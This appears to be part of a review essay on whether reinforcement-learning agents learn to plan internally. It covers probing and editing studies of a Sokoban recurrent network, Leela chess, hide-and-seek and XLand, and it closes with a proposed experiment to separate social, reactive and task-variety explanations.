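The network received only the search's final visit shares, not the steps that led to them, so "copy" is a little too strong. It had to learn its own method of reaching similar answers in 15 layers, and that method doesn't always work. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

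Leela shows that a network can learn some lookahead when it trains to match a search, but not that playing against others for reward would be enough to produce lookahead. The box-pushing agent that Bush and colleagues studied had no search to imitate, so it is a cleaner test of what reward alone can produce, although it had no opponent whose replies it had to predict.

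## How agents trained alone on many puzzles plan

The box-pushing agent learned to play Sokoban from reward alone. In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets, and nothing moves unless the player moves it. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. Each step carries a small penalty. Scoring a quick point can make the level unsolvable. For example, if one target lies at the mouth of a corridor and another box sits at the far end, pushing a box onto that target seals the corridor. A good player therefore has to check what a push will block before making it.

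### A network that computes several times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most later studies examine. Its memory has the same layout as the puzzle, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Every update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbors and a rough summary of the whole board. The standard version has three layers and makes three passes through all of them, called ticks, before each move.

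Nothing in this design imitates a planning algorithm. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels, while three other designs that imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to generalize to new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The extra steps gave the agents no new information, so they wouldn't have helped an agent that always responds to the same board in the same way, but the trained agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

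### More levels, harder levels

The researchers varied the number of training levels, all of which came from the same generator. With 10,000 levels, the standard network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. If the networks had been memorizing levels, the larger one should have had the bigger gap, because it can store more answers. The larger network's performance also dropped less on levels with seven boxes after training with four, by 3.5 points compared with 18.5 for the smaller one.

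Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels than agents trained on more levels did on theirs. Guez and colleagues think that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead an agent gradually toward the harder ones. Variety therefore helped agents learn to solve the levels, whereas in the compression argument it matters because stored answers would take up too much memory.

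The effect of training difficulty is less clear. The researchers defined medium levels as those a weak agent had failed ten times, and hard levels as those a stronger agent had failed ten times. A nine-layer, one-tick version of the network, trained on medium levels, solved 94% of medium levels and 80% of hard ones. It generalized to harder levels, but without a matching agent trained on easy levels, we can't tell how much the difficulty of its training contributed to this.

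### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained a standard DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels, then looked for a plan inside it. For every square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never, and they could find the correct one only by watching the rest of the episode. They used a linear probe to predict each answer from the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

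"Never" is right for most squares, so plain accuracy would flatter a lazy probe. The researchers instead used a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives all five answers equal weight. For each answer, it combines the share of the probe's predictions that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Averaging the published figures for the middle layer gives these scores:

| Information given to the probe | Agent's path | Box pushes |
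|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, nine squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighboring squares to a probe's input helps a lot when the probe reads the raw board but very little when it reads the network's memory. The network has evidently already gathered the relevant information into its memory of each square.

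### How the plan grows

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes can grow during the same tick. Some grow forward from a box, others backward from a target, and the two kinds often meet in the middle. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a classical method that searches from both ends to reduce computation.

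They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During those ticks, the plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent went on to do, as measured over 1,000 episodes.

To count as planning, the process also has to evaluate the routes. In one hand-made level, the first plan took a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one switched. But these are selected examples, and an early bad route might only be the unfinished output of a fixed rule.

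A test with sealed-off corridors provides better evidence. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end. As the corridor lengthened from 2 squares to 14, the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels rose from zero to three. The arrows suggest that the agent needed this time to extend a path backward from the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the plan included what the bad push would block, and the agent stopped planning that push. Any computation that passes information from square to square would also take longer in a longer corridor, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the network compares plans.

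The process also works on boards unlike those in training. Routes still formed when the researchers removed the agent from the board. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. But when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan sometimes stayed the same. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

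### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether these plans control behavior, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. Without intervention, it took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to every square on the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. They left the rest of the long path unedited, so the agent had to work that part out itself. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box.

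An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers used random probes, scaled to a similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% is better evidence than the more striking 98.8%, because random edits almost never worked for boxes in the third layer. On the agent's path, results for the five random probes varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points in the third layer, that at least one of them must have worked in most levels. Some arbitrary disturbances were evidently enough to drive the agent off the short path.

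The edits could also improve the agent's play. It solved none of another 200 corridor levels without thinking time, but adding the missing part of the plan to its memory let it solve some of them.

Bush and colleagues then checked when the plans appear, using versions of the agent saved during the first fifth of training. The versions whose plans the probes could decode well also solved more levels when given time to think. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

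Plans are easy to change in hand-made levels with two clear routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise edit on their own DRC, using about 24,000 cases from the standard hard levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if editing to any of the three other directions worked. For edits to the agent's own path, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

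Many of the box edits failed because they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, and the rest of the network's memory still contained information that counted against the move. The difference between boxes and paths suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go, and that the agent's path follows from that plan. The box plans reach far ahead, as the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

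### Pacing to gain time

This agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They found that the agent uses the loops to gain time for planning, even though every step lowers its score by a tenth of a point.

The plans were worse than usual when a loop began. On hard levels, the probe scored 0.51 at the start of a loop, compared with 0.68 at matching moments in other episodes, and the plan then improved about 60% faster per step than outside loops. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent when it was about to enter a loop and held it still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for 30 steps or more.

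The researchers also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same. The reward had no term for thinking, but the agents learned through training to accept a penalty in exchange for extra computation.

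The extra time helps because the agent tends to commit too soon. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. On levels it could solve only with those steps, when it didn't have them, it placed its first box about four steps too early.

### How the weights build a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the same network. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a different channel, which works like a map of the whole board. Of the 96 channels across the three layers, 59 store planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

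The network builds a route with kernels, small grids of weights that let each square affect its neighbors:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate a few moves next to them.
2. Others extend the path. If "push right" is active on one square, the kernel activates it on the next square to the right. Matching kernels work backward from the targets, and weaker ones allow turns.
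3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last stretch, so another route can grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so the second step contains part of a model of the environment that nobody built into the network.

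The researchers observed the third step on a large hand-made level. A path growing backward from the target took the wrong branch at a fork and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back along the path, which then grew down the other branch and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

A separate set of channels stores moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, these channels hold the second move until the agent has made the first. Without them, the two moves would suppress each other.

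To check their labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers strengthened the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4, it could keep a long enough path intact to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

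### Is this a learned optimizer?

The 2025 paper concludes that the agent is a learned optimizer. The 2024 paper, however, defines search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It reports failed attempts to find a stored value for each plan, and concludes with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense.

The later analysis found a mechanism that partly fills that role. Paths that reach a target gain activation, those that hit obstacles lose it, and competition between activations determines which path the agent follows. The activations do not account for a path's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because a shorter path connects a box to a target sooner and this gives it an advantage in the competition.

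This meets the three conditions for planning, since the network forms routes, rejects those that fail and acts on the rest. It also fits the idea of a learned optimizer whose criterion differs from the training reward, though the difference is harmless here. But the optimizer is very specialized. The method the researchers found connects boxes to targets on a grid, and nothing about it suggests that the network could apply the same search to a different kind of goal.

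### Pursuers in Mini PacMan

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues looked at Mini PacMan, where, unlike in Sokoban, a plan can fail because something else moved. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts use a standard pathfinding algorithm to chase it. After the agent eats a power pill, the ghosts flee, and for 20 turns it can eat them for extra points.

The researchers trained a standard DRC on random 13-by-13 mazes. Probes for the agent's path over the rest of the episode had worked in Sokoban but found little here. That is not surprising, because the agent has to visit every square with food on it, and what it should do later depends on where the ghosts go. Probes for the squares it would visit in the next 16 steps worked better. The routes they showed often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed during play.

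The researchers call these results very preliminary. They couldn't tell what the network stored about the agent's route. It may have stored only whether the agent would visit each square, at that square's position in the network's memory, or it may also have stored the direction of travel, spread across neighboring positions. They suspect that the agent plans in terms of something their probes only approximate. They also report no interventions in this game, so nobody has shown that these routes guide the agent.

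Bush and colleagues did not probe the network for anything about the ghosts, so they did not test whether it predicts where a ghost will go or how a ghost would respond if the agent turned left instead of right. The agent could avoid a ghost by making such predictions, or just by following a rule to keep away from the ghost's current position. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether the agent models the ghosts.

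It would be an easy game in which to look for one, because the ghosts follow a known algorithm. An experimenter could work out where each ghost would go in response to either turn and test whether a probe recovers both destinations. The experimenter could then edit a ghost's predicted position and see whether the planned route moves away from it.

### How far the result extends

Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well because the whole board is visible, each push affects only nearby squares, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

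Researchers also found similar plans in other networks. A DRC with nine layers needed only one tick per move. A network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory seemed to refine its plan from one layer to the next, working out the box routes before the agent's path. But both networks also preserve the layout of the board.

Guez and colleagues had tested a recurrent network that kept its memory in a single flat list. Trained on the same Sokoban levels, it solved 74% of new ones. A network of this kind also did no better when given extra time to compute. Training on many varied puzzles therefore did not produce the signs of planning in every network, and the way a network arranges its memory seems to matter too.

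## How planning in the two kinds of agent compares

The best evidence of planning comes from the Sokoban agent, which trained alone. Varied puzzles may be better training for planning than other agents are, but planning may also just be easier to find in Sokoban. The table compares the Sokoban agent with four networks that trained with other agents or against copies of themselves.

| Agent and training | What probes decode | Do edits change behavior? | How far ahead | Does extra thinking time help? | Unfamiliar conditions |
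|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent: alone, on many puzzles | Its own path and the boxes' routes | Yes | 50 steps or more | Yes | Solves new levels and routes around new walls |
| Leela's chess network: self-play, imitating a search | Its own later moves and the opponent's replies | Yes for its own moves, no clear effect for replies | Its third turn and, weakly, its fourth | Makes only one pass per move | Solves many unusually tactical puzzles |
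| Landmark agents: two teammates, shuffled order | Where teammates will end up | Not tried | Up to 25 steps | Has no memory to use it with | Cope with strangers |
| OpenAI Five: self-play in teams | Coming attacks by both sides | Not tried | 30 to 90 seconds | Not tried | Probes predicted some attacks against human champions |
| Model-free prisoner's dilemma agents: learners and random opponents | Not tried | Not tried | Unknown | Not tried | Adapt to new random opponents |

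The distances in the fourth column measure different things. In Sokoban and chess, researchers changed information about later moves and the agent's present choice changed too. In the landmark task and Dota 2, the distance is only how far ahead a probe can predict events.

Most of the gaps in the lower rows are there because no one has run the experiment, not because the agents failed a test. The closest experiment to an intervention on a team agent's plans removed the "hold" units in the poking task, but those units may encode only where the partner is now.

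### Why the rows are hard to compare

Architecture alone can change how an agent does on these tests. Bush and colleagues trained two rearranged versions of their Sokoban network for 100 million steps each. With nine layers and one tick per move, the network solved 94.2% of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve 5.3% more of the medium-difficulty levels. With one layer and nine ticks, it solved 84.9% of new levels and gained only 0.8% from thinking time. Yet the researchers found plans in both versions using probes and edits. So if a team-game agent gained nothing from extra thinking time, that would be only weak evidence that it doesn't plan.

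Researchers can also miss a plan by looking for it in the wrong form. Bush and colleagues tried to decode the Sokoban agent's actions from one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters as the ones that decoded the plan square by square, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network stored its plan by location, so a researcher who had looked only for a list of coming actions might have concluded that there was no plan. For an agent that shares a kitchen or fights on a large map, the form to look for is much less obvious.

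Other players also make a real plan harder to detect. Researchers score a probe against what the agent goes on to do, which in Sokoban depends only on the agent. If another player's move has a 10% chance of making the agent replan at each step, a plan has a 19% chance of lasting 16 steps and a 0.5% chance of lasting 50, so even a probe that read the plan perfectly would score badly. This may partly explain why probes in Mini PacMan worked better over 16 steps than over a whole episode. One remedy is to score the probe only on episodes in which the other players do what the agent had reason to expect.

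The Sokoban and chess agents can see the whole board too. When an opponent is out of sight, it can be hard to tell an agent's memory of where it last saw the opponent from its prediction of where the opponent is going. Unlike the other agents in the table, the chess network was also trained to imitate a search.

Researchers have examined some agents much more closely than others. Much of the multi-agent work that Poupart and colleagues review measures how much each agent contributes to its team or how far the agents' policies differ, and neither measurement would reveal a plan. Researchers have begun to look for plans and predictions together in driving, where *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to search for the car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

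### Hide-and-seek against solitary exploration

A fairer comparison would give agents with different training the same tests. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* did this with its hide-and-seek agents. The hiders earn a point at each step if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite reward. Agents get no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the arena. Even so, hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. The seekers then learned to ride to the shelter on top of a box, so the hiders began locking every box before they built.

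The researchers gave the trained network a new output layer and trained it further on solitary tasks. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and one that had already learned to explore without competing. The exploring agent's reward was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times it had visited the current state. A first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth visit earned 0.01, so the reward pushed the agent toward states it had rarely visited.

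| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek network did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring network |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the hidden order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
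| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on every marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from scratch, with slightly slower learning |

(In object counting, the researchers left the network as it was and trained only a small classifier on its memory.)

These differences are small and come from three training runs each, or six for the blueprint task. The researchers suspect that the network reused what it had learned about perceiving its surroundings, but that its skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to transfer.

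They also ran the tests on copies of the network saved at each stage of the arms race. Scores on lock and return rose from stage to stage, and the last copy did 20% better than the first. But on the two building tasks, a copy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones. The first copy was also by far the best at counting, an ability that later training destroyed. If the arms race had built up a general ability to plan, the later copies should have been better at building too, so the results look more like improving memory and navigation.

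The tests do little to distinguish the social view from the variety view, because the solitary agent never had a range of goals to achieve. Its results also depended on which kind of novelty the designers chose to reward. Agents rewarded for new box positions learned to handle boxes better than agents rewarded for novelty in everything they observed, and did better on three of the five tests.

Another experiment with the same game is more useful here because the researchers kept self-play and varied the surroundings. With one player on each side and random walls, the agents went through all six stages of strategy. Without the walls, they went through only two. When the team size varied from one to three, still without walls, they went through four. So richer surroundings and larger, more varied teams both extended the arms race. But neither change only adds variety, since walls are useful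 for building shelters and a larger team can do more work.

### XLand: varied tasks and varied company

DeepMind's XLand varies both the tasks and the other players. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on two- and three-player games in computer-generated 3D worlds. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Agents could see their own goal but not anyone else's. Some of the other players stood still or moved at random, and others were agents from earlier rounds of training. The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve.

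The agent failed a task that needed only a little social insight. Another player followed it around, and it would have earned reward whenever that player stood on a certain floor, but it never led the player there. Stooke and colleagues attribute this to a missing theory of mind: the agent couldn't see the follower's goal, so it needed to experiment with the follower's behavior but did not.

The same agent did experiment with objects. When a task required it to arrange three cubes in a particular way, it reshuffled them for most of a minute until it found, by chance, an arrangement that worked. Training on a huge variety of tasks with other players had produced trial and error with cubes but, in this case, not with another player.

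The agent succeeded at an easy version of the follower task after thirty minutes of further training. This doesn't show that it had acquired an opponent model, because it could succeed by walking to the right floor and waiting for the follower to arrive.

XLand provides little evidence about emergent planning, since the designers built part of the evaluation of options into the network. When a goal can be met in several ways, a module estimates the reward from each and helps the agent switch to the best. Stooke and colleagues also looked for information in the network's activations, and what they report finding mostly concerns the agent's own situation, such as whether it is holding an object or has reached its goal, rather than what other players intend.

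DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team later trained one agent alone and another on an even mix of solo and two-player tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), both agents could try an unfamiliar task several times, keeping their memory between attempts. The solo agent improved on more than 80% of its test tasks and the mixed one on almost 90%. It is tempting to credit the company, but the comparison isn't a fair one:

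| | Solo agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 353 million | 533 million |
| Training steps | 100 billion | 70 billion |
| Objects fixed in place | None | In some tasks |

The team warns against comparing results from different parts of the paper. Both agents learned a model that predicted rewards and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead, so neither was model-free.

In two-player tasks that one player could solve alone, the mixed agent did much better with a copy of itself than with a partner that moved at random. This shows that it benefits from a competent partner, but it might do so without predicting anything the partner does.

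In the paper's cleanest comparison, solitary agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. A wider range of tasks therefore helps an agent generalize even when it trains alone. The team didn't test whether it also makes the agent plan.

Some recent work with language models also trains every model with an opponent and varies the games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model trained by self-play on several games averaged 59.5% across a set of familiar and new games, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on one game. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave the best results on six of nine reasoning benchmarks. These results suggest that variety helps, but they can't show whether having an opponent matters. *SPIRAL* also compares self-play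 with training against a fixed opponent, but this changes only the type of opponent. The models' earlier training on human writing further complicates the comparison.

### An experiment that could separate the three views

None of these studies changes only the company and then looks for plans inside the network. A single grid world would be enough to do both. The agent would push boxes onto targets, as in Sokoban, while an obstacle moved around the board and sometimes blocked a corridor. Every agent would have the same network as the Sokoban agent, the same reward, a full view of the board and the same amount of training. Only the obstacle would differ:

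- With one script, it follows the same rule in every level.
- With many scripts, each level uses one of 1,000 rules, such as patrolling a corridor, chasing the agent or guarding a target.
- As a learner, it trains alongside the agent and earns reward for delaying it.

Each version would run twice, once with 100 box layouts and once with 100,000, to separate the effect of variety in the puzzles from that of variety in the obstacle. A learning obstacle may also make the levels harder, so the researchers should compare agents at equal success rates as well as after equal training time.

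The thinking-time test from Sokoban needs one change, which is to stop the obstacle while the agent stands still. Otherwise the agent could use the extra steps to watch the obstacle and work out its rule. The test also needs many levels, since the gains may be small. With success rates near 50%, the difference between two agents' success rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on 1,000 levels and 0.7 points on 10,000.

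Researchers would probe for the agent's path and the boxes' routes, as before, and also for the obstacle's responses to the agent's moves. To label these responses, they would send the agent left in one run and right in another, starting from the same position, and record where the obstacle goes each time. To pass the test, a probe would have to recover both responses before the agent moves, and do so better than the usual baselines.

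The researchers would then edit the activations to indicate that the obstacle will block the left-hand corridor if the agent goes that way. An agent that considers the obstacle's responses when planning ahead should go right instead, and its plans for boxes elsewhere should stay the same. Random edits would again serve as a control. Finally, the researchers would test every agent on new layouts, new scripts and learning obstacles from separate training runs.

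Supporters of the three views should expect different results:

| View | One script | Many scripts | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning among other agents produces planning | Little prediction of replies | Some prediction of replies | Strongest prediction of replies, largest effect of edits and most benefit from thinking time |
| Reactive rules and shared habits are enough | Agent learns the obstacle's routine | Agent learns one cautious rule for all obstacles | Agent learns habits that suit this learner and fails with others |
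| Varied tasks produce planning | Planning only with many layouts | Planning even with few layouts | Planning only to the extent that the learner's behavior is varied |

Skeptics could accept that the agents plan the boxes' routes, since the Sokoban results already show that. They would still expect the agent to handle the obstacle with a simple rule, such as keeping away from its current position. If so, editing its predictions of the obstacle's replies should not change the agent's behavior, even if a probe can decode those predictions.

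The social and variety views are harder to separate, because a learning obstacle both varies its behavior and responds to the agent. Another group of agents could train against recordings of the learner's movements, which have much the same variety but don't respond to the agent. All the agents would then take the thinking-time and route-editing tests on levels without an obstacle. If agents trained against the live learner planned their routes better than those trained against recordings, the learner's responses would matter in their own right. If both groups planned equally well, and better than agents trained with one script, variety would be the more likely explanation.

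A single positive result would not show whether planning depends on the network's architecture, because this network is so well suited to grids. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a network that keeps its memory in a flat list. If the presence of other agents or variety in training produced planning only in the grid-shaped network, the network's design would matter at least as much as what it trained on.
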